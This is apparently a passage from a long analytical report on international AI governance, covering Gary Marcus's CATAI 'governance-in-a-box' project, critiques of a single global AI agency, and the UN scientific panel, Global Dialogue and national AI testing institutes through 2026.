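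American politics may explain part of the retreat. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reported that American and Chinese officials had just discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. OpenAI's plan for common incident reports suited those talks. A global regulator had much less chance. On 22 September President Trump told the United Nations that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

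Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council the next day, and both called for international cooperation on safety standards. Amodei said the risks were "bigger than any one company", and both men promised to slow down if they saw a threat. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), their companies had each released new models in the week since they first called for pacing the most advanced AI. A company can call for pacing and still judge a particular model safe to release, but the releases show why Marcus did not want companies to make that judgement alone.

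Anthropic's position seems to have moved towards firmer rules. In 2023 Amodei co-signed a proposal for a panel with no regulatory authority, but SiliconANGLE reported that he had since argued for rules closer to those of the FAA, which can ground aircraft. The FAA is a national regulator, so this does not amount to support for a global one, although Anthropic has also backed the idea of an international watchdog.

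There is less evidence about the other two companies, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed common standards with world leaders at the G7 summit in France in June 2026. SiliconANGLE credited Altman with the idea of a forum at those talks, and did not list Microsoft among the companies present. Suleyman has run Microsoft's consumer AI division since 2024, but he proposed the 2023 panel before he joined, so his proposal does not commit the company.

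At the end of November 2026, Altman and Brockman returned to part of their original plan. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI should surpass people, with safeguards in place before each further step. In 2023 they had wanted a new international organisation to back such an agreement. Without that organisation, each laboratory would have little way to check that its rivals were complying.

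## What was CATAI, and what became of it?

Marcus announced the Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI (CATAI) in Geneva on 7 July 2023, without waiting for governments or AI companies to create an agency. CATAI was a private organisation that planned to help governments regulate AI by offering them a ready-made package of tools and advice, which Marcus called "governance-in-a-box". Karen Bakker, a geographer at the University of British Columbia, worked on it with Marcus and Reuel. Its first philanthropic partner was Omidyar Network, founded by eBay's creator, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife Pam. As of December 2026, CATAI has no publicly known tools, publications or client governments.

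In the keynote, Marcus described two possible futures, according to *Good bot, bad bot Visions that offer two futures for humanity* (Devlin, 2023). In one, AI revolutionises medicine and helps with climate change and elderly care. In the other, it leads to rampant cybercrime, war and anarchy. The next day, Marcus wrote that he, Reuel and Bakker had been working on governance-in-a-box for two months, so they had begun around the time of the Senate hearing.

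### What was in the box?

The package would have contained tools, training, consulting and best practices for regulating AI. Marcus wanted the tools to help officials audit AI systems and examine new ones before release, checking for problems such as bias, unreliability and misinformation. He called them "turnkey", meaning a government could use them without developing anything itself. CATAI would have worked with the agencies already drafting standards, and each country could have adapted the package to its own needs.

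CATAI would offer the package to countries that lacked the expertise to design their own rules. They would pay very little because philanthropists would cover part of the cost. Marcus did not say how much the package would cost to produce or whether any country had asked for it.

He thought the general principles, such as transparency and accountability, were already well known, and hoped CATAI would help countries "put teeth into those expectations". Tools can do only part of that. An audit can show that a chatbot is biased, but a government still needs a law before it can fine the developer.

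One of Marcus's two arguments for the plan was that large technology companies would have to take procedures seriously if many countries used the same ones. As part of this argument, he repeated the doubtful claim he had made to the Senate that companies might otherwise have to train a separate model for every country. The rest of the argument is stronger, because companies would find it harder to ignore fifty ministries than one.

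Common procedures, though, conflict somewhat with a package that every country can customise. Countries could resolve this by using the same tests but setting their own pass marks. A developer would then need to test its chatbot only once to know which countries would accept it.

The other argument was speed. Laws and treaties can take many years, whereas a small private organisation could start immediately, and Marcus hoped countries would quickly adopt a good package. CATAI could certainly have written an auditing tool faster than governments could negotiate a treaty. But a country that wanted to make audits compulsory would usually have had to pass a law first, and CATAI couldn't have sped up that process.

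### How a small country might have used it

Suppose Fiji, which has fewer than a million people, adopted the package to help its health ministry decide whether the ministry should put a commercial chatbot on its website. CATAI's advisers would adapt a standard test to Fiji's laws and languages and train a few officials to run it. The officials would ask the chatbot the same 300 common health questions in English and in Fijian, and a doctor would mark the answers. If 15 answers were wrong in English and 75 in Fijian, the error rates would be 5% and 25%.

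The ministry could then reject the chatbot, or offer it only in English until the developer improved it. Without the package, the ministry might have relied on the developer's own test results, which might not have covered Fijian. Fiji might not need a new law, because a government can set conditions for the products it buys.

It would have much less influence over the chatbot that Fijians use on their phones. The officials could run the same test on that product, but neither they nor CATAI could demand to see its training data, or the next version before its release. Fiji could threaten to block the product, but losing such a small market would matter little to a large American company.

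Companies have also made threats. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, recall that Sam Altman threatened to withdraw OpenAI's products from Europe if the EU's AI Act required companies to disclose copyrighted material in their training data. Thierry Breton, the responsible European commissioner, refused to give in, and Altman backed down. Breton could do this because the EU has about 450 million people, many of them with money to spend. A minister from a small country such as Fiji would have much less leverage.

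Banding together would help countries only if their combined population were large enough. Fifty countries the size of Fiji would have about a tenth of the EU's population. A few populous countries, such as Nigeria and Bangladesh, would make a bigger difference, but they would also have to act together when a company refused to cooperate. Harris and Deb concluded that banding together was the only real solution to threats of withdrawal. CATAI could have encouraged governments to do this, but it had no way to enforce their commitment.

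### A private body with no members

Marcus and Reuel had left the IAAI's legal form open. With CATAI they chose a private body, which had no legal powers but did not need a treaty, member states or the consent of any company.

Like ICAO, CATAI would have advised governments and left them to make their own laws. But Marcus described nothing like ICAO's published audits, so a country that accepted the package and then ignored it would have faced no pressure from its neighbours.

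CATAI also lacked the broad membership planned for the IAAI. Its founders were three academics at North American universities, offering best practices to governments elsewhere. Those governments could have refused or changed the package, so this is much less worrying than a global regulator with the same three founders would be. Still, a ministry without the expertise to write AI rules may also find it hard to judge rules written by others.

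Marcus wrote that CATAI was not in "fundamental conflict" with governments building their own regulatory frameworks, and that he hoped it would prompt a joint effort in which governments would play an important part.

### Why did Marcus turn to philanthropy?

By July 2023, some world leaders supported international regulation, but Marcus had little confidence in their approach. He still worried about regulatory capture, and the "photo ops" he had seen so far left him doubtful that scientists and civil society would have a real say. He thought philanthropists might be able to start something faster and more independent than governments and technology companies would create together.

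Philanthropy suited CATAI's work because the countries that most need help with auditing may be unable to pay for it, and foundations can take risks that a finance ministry would avoid. Harris and Deb point to Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, who gave the United Nations $1 billion in 1997 when the United States was withholding its dues.

But donors have interests too. Harris and Deb acknowledge that "philanthropic wealth is never apolitical" and call for checks on the power of anyone who funds an international AI institution. Marcus proposed no such checks for CATAI. Omidyar Network's money came from a technology fortune, though not from one of the companies that CATAI was likely to audit. Omidyar Network recognised the general problem in *Bending Generative AI’s Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future* (2023), which argued that decisions about technology should not rest with a few,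 "whether corporations, governments, or the wealthy".

### After the launch

CATAI lost one of its three founders within six weeks. Bakker fell ill in June after speaking at the Aspen Ideas Festival and was already sick when Marcus gave his keynote. She died on 14 August 2023, according to the UBC Department of Geography's *Remembering Dr. Karen Bakker*. In *Karen Bakker, 1971-2023*, Marcus wrote that she had launched CATAI's website with him and Reuel and had worked with them almost until her final days.

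Bakker was best known for her research on water and for *The Sounds of Life*, a book about how digital technology can help people listen to animals. She had also founded a programme on water governance at her university, sold a company and worked with politicians in Vancouver. Marcus credited her with much of what he knew about "how governments do and don't work", which would have been useful to CATAI because it was going to advise them. But there is no evidence that her death caused the organisation to stop working.

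Marcus expected to announce more partnerships "before long". None is publicly known, and the value of Omidyar Network's support is unclear too. Marcus announced a collaboration without mentioning a sum, and Omidyar Network's own publications say little more:

- September 2023: Omidyar Network promised to help civil society develop technical audit capabilities, which was CATAI's field, but did not mention CATAI. It warned that by most accounts there were only two to three years left before AI models became too sophisticated and embedded to audit or inspect.
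- December 2023: Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million for the responsible development of generative AI. One of the partners it named was Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that would expand its work on auditing AI. CATAI was not among them, though the announcement gave examples rather than a complete list.
- March 2024: the latest entry in a list of current investments published by Omidyar Network dates from this month. The list includes $200,000 for Humane Intelligence but has no entry for CATAI.

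These sources do not rule out a grant. Small projects often receive money through a larger organisation, and the list does not always name the project. One entry is for "AI Now, a project of Aspiration", while another records $150,000 to Aspiration with no stated purpose. Omidyar Network may also have offered advice or introductions instead of money.

The list does suggest how much support CATAI might have expected. Omidyar Network approved 49 of the listed investments between the Geneva keynote and March 2024, and the largest was $400,000. Harris and Deb thought that a team of 50 to 60 experts working for three years would cost tens of millions of dollars. If the total were $30 million, each expert would cost about $180,000 a year, so $400,000 would pay for roughly two experts for a year. Two people could build and maintain a useful test for chatbots, but they could hardly advise dozens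 of governments as well.

The best evidence that CATAI was still active after 2023 is that Harris and Deb, writing in September 2024, named it as an example of infrastructure "already in development". Anamitra Deb was well placed to know, as Omidyar Network's managing director of responsible technology. But their description of its work ("turnkey tools, training, consulting and best practices") closely follows Marcus's announcement, and they mentioned no finished tool or country using one. At most, this suggests that Deb considered CATAI active fourteen months after its launch.

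Harris and Deb also proposed a much larger organisation with a similar purpose, the Interim International AI Institution. One or more philanthropists would fund it for three years, after which it could pass to the United Nations. It would give lawmakers anywhere in the world legal, technical and translation support, and help them make their rules compatible. Harris and Deb had found that even legislators in California lacked people who understood both the technology and the law, so poor countries were not the only places that needed this kind of help. They did not suggest building the institution on CATAI.

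The World Economic Forum's profile *Gary Marcus*, on a website with a 2026 copyright notice, still lists him as CATAI's founder and chief executive. Organisations often leave such profiles unchanged for years, so this is poor evidence of recent activity. CATAI may have advised a government privately, but there is no public sign of it. Neither Marcus nor Omidyar Network appears to have announced that the project has ended.

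### Reuel's later research

Reuel continued to work on the technical side of AI governance. Her paper *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which lists 89 areas that need more work, took up the auditing part of CATAI's agenda. The paper is a guide for researchers, whereas CATAI was meant to give officials something they could use straight away.

The length of that list suggests that the founders were optimistic in 2023 about how soon they could develop the tools. A reader commenting on Marcus's announcement had called the technical basis for auditing "the highest priority" and warned that much work remained. Some useful tests were already possible, including simple ones like the comparison of English and Fijian answers. Finding out why a model fails in one language, or checking a developer's claims about its training data, is much harder, and a ministry would need the developer's cooperation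 as well as better tools.

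## Why did critics reject a single global agency?

Some critics feared that an international AI agency would help governments control speech. Others doubted that one body could handle so many different problems, start soon enough to matter, or achieve much if the United States or China stayed out. The doubt about the range of problems was the most damaging to the agency Marcus and Reuel described. The strength of the other objections depends on what the agency would do, because testing chatbots requires much less time and agreement than restricting who may build them.

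### Misinformation and free speech

In the Reason Foundation's commentary on the Economist article, the economist Roger Koppl argued that experts at the agency would decide what counts as misinformation, and that anyone "found to have spread misinformation" would face a penalty. The quoted words are not in the article. Marcus and Reuel wrote that the agency could ask "how wide-scale spreading of misinformation might be penalised". They were suggesting a question for the agency to study, and it concerned spreading falsehoods on a large scale rather than one person passing on an untrue story.

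Koppl accepted that governments would impose any penalties. His better argument was that the agency would give them an excuse to punish critics. A president who wanted to silence a critic could claim that an independent international body had judged the critic's statements false. Koppl compared the agency to the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration proposed and soon disbanded, and predicted that experts with this kind of power would eventually abuse it.

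Marcus's other writing gives the worry some basis. His December 2022 post *AI's Jurassic Park moment* suggested that countries might eventually have to treat misinformation like libel and allow legal action against people who create it with enough malice and in enough volume. He admitted that this would be unpopular. Fox News later reported that he hoped an international agency would help restrict misinformation made with AI.

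The comparison with libel is fairly reassuring in a country with independent courts, where a judge looks at a particular statement and the accused can defend it. Marcus's conditions would also exclude most honest mistakes. But libel harms an identifiable person who can sue, while a false claim about vaccines or an election may not. The state would then probably have to bring the case, which makes Koppl's worry serious.

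Governments can use rules against misinformation to censor. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 seek to stop chatbots "producing fake and harmful information", including content related to the "subversion of state power", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A global agency would have had to agree on a definition of misinformation with governments like China's, or let each country use its own. The agency might have made censorship look more respectable, but governments did not need it to censor, since China wrote its rules without help from any international agency.

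The measurements that Marcus and Reuel wanted first are less risky, as long as the agency is careful about what it publishes. Suppose it samples 10,000 popular posts about an election, and its checkers judge 400 of them false and find that AI produced 100 of those. It could report that 4% of the posts were false and that AI produced a quarter of the false ones. People would still dispute the checkers' judgements, but a government would find it much harder to prosecute people using these percentages than using a list of who wrote the 400 posts.

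Koppl's objection is therefore a good reason not to let the agency impose penalties or rule on individual statements. It has little bearing on tests for bias in hiring or on security advice about AI agents.

### One agency for unrelated problems

Nabil, who works at a Washington think tank, argued in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that AI raises problems too different for one organisation. Autonomous weapons are an arms control problem, facial recognition is a human rights problem, and poor countries' lack of AI is an economic development problem. He wanted existing UN agencies to deal with AI in their own fields, mostly through voluntary agreements. He pointed out that governments disagree even on narrow questions. In late 2023, five countries, including India and Russia, voted against a non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and eight, including China and Israel,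 abstained. He expected an agency with a vague mandate to have even more trouble reaching agreement.

Nabil was responding to politicians and executives who wanted a global agency, but his argument applies equally to Marcus and Reuel. They expected every industry to need its own guidelines, and their three examples already belong to different fields. Employment has the International Labour Organization (ILO), which has 187 member states. Each country sends two government representatives, one employer and one worker to the ILO's conference. This is closer to the mixed membership Marcus and Reuel wanted than either precedent they chose. The ILO could address the biased hiring chatbot, but it would be poorly suited to discussing AutoGPT.

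Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment likened AI to electricity because AI could affect every part of society. They predicted a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions with none in charge. Governments could then work on several problems at once and choose different partners for each. They could also begin with non-binding declarations, since many treaties would be impossible to agree on in the near future. The IAEA was already starting work on AI in nuclear power, and the World Health Organization on AI in medicine.

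Klein and Patrick admitted that this arrangement leaves gaps and duplicates work. It also lets a government that dislikes one organisation's rules take the matter to another, a practice political scientists call forum shopping.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) make the best case for a single body in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, which examines how earlier international bodies worked. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, so the treaty worsened climate change, a problem that a different treaty addressed. Governments took almost thirty years to agree on a correction. A body responsible for both problems might have acted sooner.

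Fragmentation is also expensive. Each organisation has to hire its own machine-learning experts, who are in short supply, and a small charity or a poor country cannot send someone to every meeting. Cihon and colleagues responded to the claim that AI is too varied for one body by arguing that many governments have an environment ministry even though nobody can say exactly where the environment ends. But they did not recommend centralising unconditionally. They warned that a badly designed agency could block better efforts, which would be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and that it would give lobbyists a single target.

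It matters which jobs the agency combines. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a team from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, divided the work among four possible institutions.

| Institution | Job | Existing model | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Find out what experts agree on about risks and opportunities | The UN's climate science panel (IPCC) | Little research to draw on, political pressure |
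| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps check compliance | ICAO, IAEA | Persuading states to take part, keeping up with AI |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Research how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse | CERN | Getting access to models, drawing safety researchers away from AI companies |

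Ho and colleagues listed the Economist article among discussions of a governance organisation, but such an organisation would cover only half of what Marcus and Reuel wanted. The tools for auditing chatbots would fit better in the safety project that Ho and colleagues also described, and the figures on misinformation would fit better in their commission.

Ho and colleagues thought some of these institutions would combine easily. For example, the commission could do its own research, and the collaborative could grow into a major centre for safety research. Ho and colleagues did not say which institutions would combine badly, but the difficulties they described suggest some that might.

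Joining the commission to the governance organisation looks risky. Ho and colleagues wanted a clear buffer between the experts and the governments. If the same organisation also wrote the standards, a government whose companies led the field would have a strong reason to fight over a finding of serious risk, or over who sat on the panel, because the finding might soon lead to restrictions on those companies. Critics, including Omaar in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, already worried that even a panel without such power would become politicised. Omaar suggested exploring a body with the single task of detecting artificial general intelligence, modelled on the institute that searches for signals from extraterrestrial life.

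The goals of spreading AI and controlling it also conflict. The IAEA does both with nuclear technology, and an AI agency could likewise reward countries with access to AI for following the rules. But staff whose job was to supply as many countries as possible might be tempted to overlook a country's poor security, and they could not get a model back once someone had copied it.

The institutions need different members, too. A scientific commission is more credible with experts from all over the world, but a safety laboratory may have to restrict its membership, because researchers who study a model closely may learn how to copy it. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, partly addresses this by placing a political council, a scientific commission, a standards agency and a laboratory under one agreement as separate bodies. This would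 avoid some duplication without making the scientists answer to the people who write the standards.

Nabil criticised Ho and colleagues for classifying institutions by function and paying too little attention to subject, such as trade or human rights. Both classifications are useful. The ILO knows much more about hiring than an AI agency would, and the World Health Organization knows much more about medicine, but both may need to test the same chatbot. One technical service could build the tests and share the results, and the existing organisations could decide how to respond. This would keep the most useful part of Marcus and Reuel's agency and avoid most of what Nabil objected to.

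Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, preferred strengthening the existing network to creating a central agency, though they called the network weak. All the G20 countries support fairness in AI, for instance, but the EU has banned many uses of facial recognition in the name of fairness, while China permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity. A central agency would have faced the same disagreement.

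### How long would it have taken?

Ludwig Siegele argued in The Economist at the end of 2023 that international bodies often start small. CERN began in 1952 in unused offices at the University of Copenhagen, and the IAEA worked out of a Vienna hotel until 1979. He wrote that ICAO "held decades of discussions" before it began to set rules for air traffic.

That last claim seems wrong, or at least much too harsh. ICAO's Council adopted its first international rules of the air in 1948, four years after countries signed the Chicago Convention. A hotel is also a poor measure of what inspectors can do. Roberts and colleagues give stronger evidence when they note that the IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantive powers only after governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

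The Kyoto Protocol took just as long. According to Cihon and colleagues, governments spent three years negotiating it and another eight bringing it into force. At that pace, an AI treaty whose negotiations began in April 2023 would have taken effect in 2034. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would then cost $1 million after four years and, if the trend lasted, about $300 after eleven. By the time the treaty took effect, almost anyone could build the kind of system it was meant to control, but its rules would have been written for a handful of rich companies.

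An agency can also be slow after it opens. The IPCC publishes its main assessments every six or seven years because thousands of scientists contribute and governments approve the final text. Klein and Patrick thought an AI report produced this way would be out of date by the time it was published.

One reply is that slow institutions should start early. Marcus and Reuel wanted to begin immediately, and waiting in 2023 would only have delayed the agency further. The founders could also plan for change. Cihon and colleagues suggest clauses that make rules expire or require members to renegotiate them, while Ho and colleagues suggest that a standards body work with faster groups of experts.

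Rejecting a single agency would not have avoided the delay either. Supporters of a regime complex hope that separate organisations will gradually learn to coordinate. This happened in trade, but it took decades for a general agreement and many smaller treaties to come together in the World Trade Organization. Individual organisations in a network can start sooner, which is an advantage, but the network as a whole may not work sooner.

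The objection about time is therefore strong against a treaty with inspectors but weak against an agency that only gives advice and builds tools. Such an agency could have opened as quickly as CATAI did, although CATAI has produced no known tools.

### What if the United States or China stayed out?

The number of members also affects how quickly they can reach an agreement. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later talks covered much more than tariffs, so size does not explain the whole difference. Still, it is understandable that some people would rather start with a coalition.

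A coalition can also agree on stricter rules. According to Cihon and colleagues, an organisation can usually have many members or demanding obligations, but not both. In 2015, negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later left anyway, and the other countries kept the weaker agreement.

The record in AI is similar. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) compares fifteen international AI bodies and agreements, scoring them one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The four that admit countries on the basis of shared values average 3.5 points out of five, and the four open to every country average 2. This evidence is modest, because most of the difference comes from two Chinese initiatives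 with one point each, one of them still a proposal. Without them, the open group would average 3. The scores also measure how much of an organisation exists, not how strict its rules are.

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is a clearer example of breadth without depth. All 193 member states adopted it, but it is not binding, and Roberts and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of them had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice. The negotiations were still difficult. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts that Russia, Iran and other countries strongly opposed the Western approach, and that the main dispute was over whether states would keep the leading role over other participants. Marcus and Reuel wanted companies and the public to help guide their agency, but universal membership would have brought in governments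 that object to sharing that role.

The argument for including everyone is partly about legitimacy. Countries that had no say in writing rules often refuse to sign them later, as some did with earlier Council of Europe treaties. Ho and colleagues write that a club of like-minded countries makes decisions more easily but may find it harder to recruit others afterwards. An excluded power can also start a rival organisation, as China has proposed to do.

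Belfield also makes a security argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. If the United States developed advanced AI in a national project, rivals that could not win the race could accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten to use force. A safety coalition would be less alarming, but China might still suspect that the coalition's real purpose was to keep American companies ahead.

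For limits on the most advanced AI, which countries join matters more than how many. Roberts and colleagues thought an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, because so few places can develop such systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts with a council of just two members, the United States and China. The draft keeps the number of parties small so that they can respond quickly, and lets the council add other powerful states later.

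Whether the United States and China can agree may depend on how close they are in AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries stopped at the same time, the United States would keep its lead, which China might find hard to accept. If the United States stopped alone, China could catch up in about seven months and then pass it. An agreement without China would therefore require American companies to give up their lead for little benefit, and an agreement without the United States would not cover the country with the most advanced models.

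An agency that tests chatbots depends much less on the US or Chinese government. If Brazil, Canada and Japan had funded one in 2023, its staff could have started testing ChatGPT for bias in hiring without waiting for Washington, Beijing or OpenAI. Marcus and Reuel's condition that both governments and companies support the agency was probably right for controlling the most powerful systems, but it was too strict for the testing they wanted to do first.

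## What did governments and the United Nations build instead?

Governments set up a UN panel of 40 scientists, a yearly UN meeting on AI that every country can attend, and institutes to test AI models. They did not create an international AI agency. The UN's advisers considered one in 2024 and declined to recommend it, but by 2026 two people involved in that work were calling for one.

### From an agency to testing institutes

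On 12 June 2023, eight weeks after the Economist article, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency "inspired by what the international agency of atomic energy is today". He added that only member states could create it, according to Organiser's *UN chief backs proposal of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). MalaysiaNow's *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) attributed the proposal to AI executives, and nothing suggests that Guterres got it from Marcus and Reuel.

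In July, Britain convened the Security Council's first meeting on AI (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart*, 2023). Guterres told the Council that some member states wanted a new UN body for AI, and he named the IAEA, ICAO and the UN's climate science panel as possible models. Marcus and Reuel had also cited the IAEA and ICAO as precedents, but these are such obvious choices that the overlap is little evidence that their proposal influenced him.

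Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was interested in similar models. Before he visited Washington that June, British newspapers reported that he was considering a research centre like CERN and a regulator like the IAEA. During the visit, he announced a summit on AI safety instead.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Guterres asked for global oversight based on the UN Charter, according to Global Issues' *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023). The European Union and the 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Britain and the United States each announced a national AI safety institute, and the participants backed a scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, but they did not found an international body like CERN or the IAEA.

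An institute of this kind asks a company for early access to a model. Its staff test whether the model can, for example, help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a computer network. The company learns the results and decides how to respond, because the British institute has no legal power to demand access or block a release. The agency proposed in the Economist article could also only have asked and advised. But the British institute belongs to one government and concentrates on severe risks, whereas Marcus and Reuel were also worried about bias and everyday errors.

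In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed a network to share methods for testing AI. Kenya was the only African founder, and China was not a member. In 2025, Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). Its members compare ways of measuring AI, but none has to adopt another's tests.

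Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. They had no permanent staff or charter, and each host chose its own priorities. In Paris, in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. A year later in New Delhi, Guterres argued for working through the UN because AI's future could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", according to the United Nations (2026).

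### Why the UN's advisers did not recommend an agency

Guterres had set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its roughly 40 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and one of its two chairs was James Manyika, a Google executive. Marcus and Reuel wanted a similar mix of people to guide their agency, but the advisory body could only make recommendations and had less than a year to do so.

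In December 2023 the advisers published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which listed seven functions that international institutions should carry out, from building scientific agreement (the softest) to holding people to account under agreed norms (the hardest). They borrowed ideas from existing bodies. Experts would assess AI as climate scientists assess the climate, but more often, perhaps every six months. Countries would pool knowledge and equipment as they do at CERN. Governments would report AI incidents, drawing on the IAEA's work on nuclear safety and the World Health Organization's tracking of disease.

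The advisers also estimated how long it might take to set up each kind of work:

| Work | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Assessing the science, spotting new risks, classifying models by risk | 6–12 months |
| Setting standards, training officials, joint research | 12–24 months |
| Negotiating norms, whether binding or not | 24–36 months |
| Enforcement, emergency response, monitoring and verification | More than 36 months |

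The first estimate proved optimistic. Governments agreed in September 2024 to set up a scientific panel and received its first report 21 months later. If monitoring and verification overran by the same proportion, they would take more than five years from the date of agreement.

The advisers wrote that they could not rule out a need for binding rules and global enforcement. They thought new coordinating and supervisory functions should go to "a new organizational structure", but did not yet propose any single model.

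The UN's advisory body on AI was more definite in its final report, published in September 2024. It wrote that the case for an agency with "reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers" had not yet been made, and found that member states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization".

The second reason was probably decisive. The advisers wanted proposals that governments could realistically carry out within a year, and no agency with inspectors could have been set up that quickly, however good the case for it. The advisers left room to change their minds about the first reason, adding that governments might have to consider a stronger institution if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

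The agency the advisers turned down was closer to OpenAI's 2023 authority than to the IAAI. They recommended quite a lot of what Marcus and Reuel had asked for, in separate pieces:

- A scientific panel to assess AI.
- A policy dialogue between governments, with other groups taking part.
- An exchange for technical standards, set up with the existing standards organisations.
- A network of centres to train public officials and entrepreneurs.
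- A global fund to give poorer countries data, skills and computing power.
- A framework for the data that developers use to train AI.
- A small AI office inside the UN Secretariat, which the advisers called the "glue" for the rest.

The fund partly resembled CATAI's governance-in-a-box. The advisers suggested it could supply a set of tools for testing security and safety, so that small users would not have to check everything themselves. It could also pay for modest models, such as one that trains farmers in their own language. The advisers did not intend the fund to buy the quantities of computing power that even rich countries struggle to get.

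Guterres supported all seven recommendations. The UN now has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which does much of what the advisers wanted the AI office to do. But in July 2026, almost two years after the final report, Guterres was still preparing his recommendations for the fund.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly set their terms in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals rather than as government representatives. No more than two may come from the same country or institution. Each year they write a summary report that should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Their mandate excludes military AI.

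The panel's biggest weakness is that it has no right to see a company's models or data. The interim report had called for arrangements with companies on access to information, but the panel depends on what companies agree to share. The company-backed panel that Suleyman and colleagues proposed in 2023 would have had the same problem.

According to the United Nations, the panel first warned in June 2026 that AI could do "catastrophic harm", either by itself or in the hands of malicious people. Its members also thought AI was developing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the panel's preliminary report also presented evidence of human rights violations, greater harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. This range of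 concerns is closer to Marcus and Reuel's list than to OpenAI's focus on existential risk.

In November the panel published a short brief on helping countries build their own capacity. AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. The panel recommended that countries test AI in their own languages to find out where it fails, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). CATAI's package could have helped a health ministry do this. The brief came only four months after the preliminary report, and the panel has so far avoided the six-year cycle that made critics doubt a climate-style panel for AI.

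The panel also overlaps with Bengio's report, which began at Bletchley. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended keeping the two separate but coordinated, for instance through shared advisers and joint events. The independent report could offer technical depth, and the UN could give the findings political legitimacy. Merging them too closely could slow the independent experts or make the UN process less inclusive. Keeping them separate seems sensible, although it gives a ministry with only one AI specialist two sets of findings to read.

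The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres later noted that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The meeting was a gain for them, since the Bletchley summit had invited only 28 countries and the testing network had started with nine.

Guterres opened the meeting by arguing that without common ways to test systems and assign responsibility, "a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs, divides the world — and protects no one" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Marcus and Reuel made the same complaint in 2023, and OpenAI and many others have made it since.

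Guterres wanted common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of checking their risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge for companies. Companies that signed would test any system children can reach for dangers specific to children, with independent oversight of the testing. They would also prevent these systems from making sexual images of children and have them direct children in distress to human help. He asked companies to disclose their systems' carbon emissions and use of water and land. All of this was voluntary. The dialogue can discuss standards but cannot impose them, and it will meet again in New York in 2027.

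By then, more than 20 countries had nominated centres for the training network. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) names China among them. The fund would have to work on a very different scale from the industry. Private investment in AI infrastructure had reached almost half a trillion dollars the year before, and Guterres called public spending on AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison.

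### American opposition and a Chinese alternative

In March 2024 the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. The US position changed under President Trump. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI.

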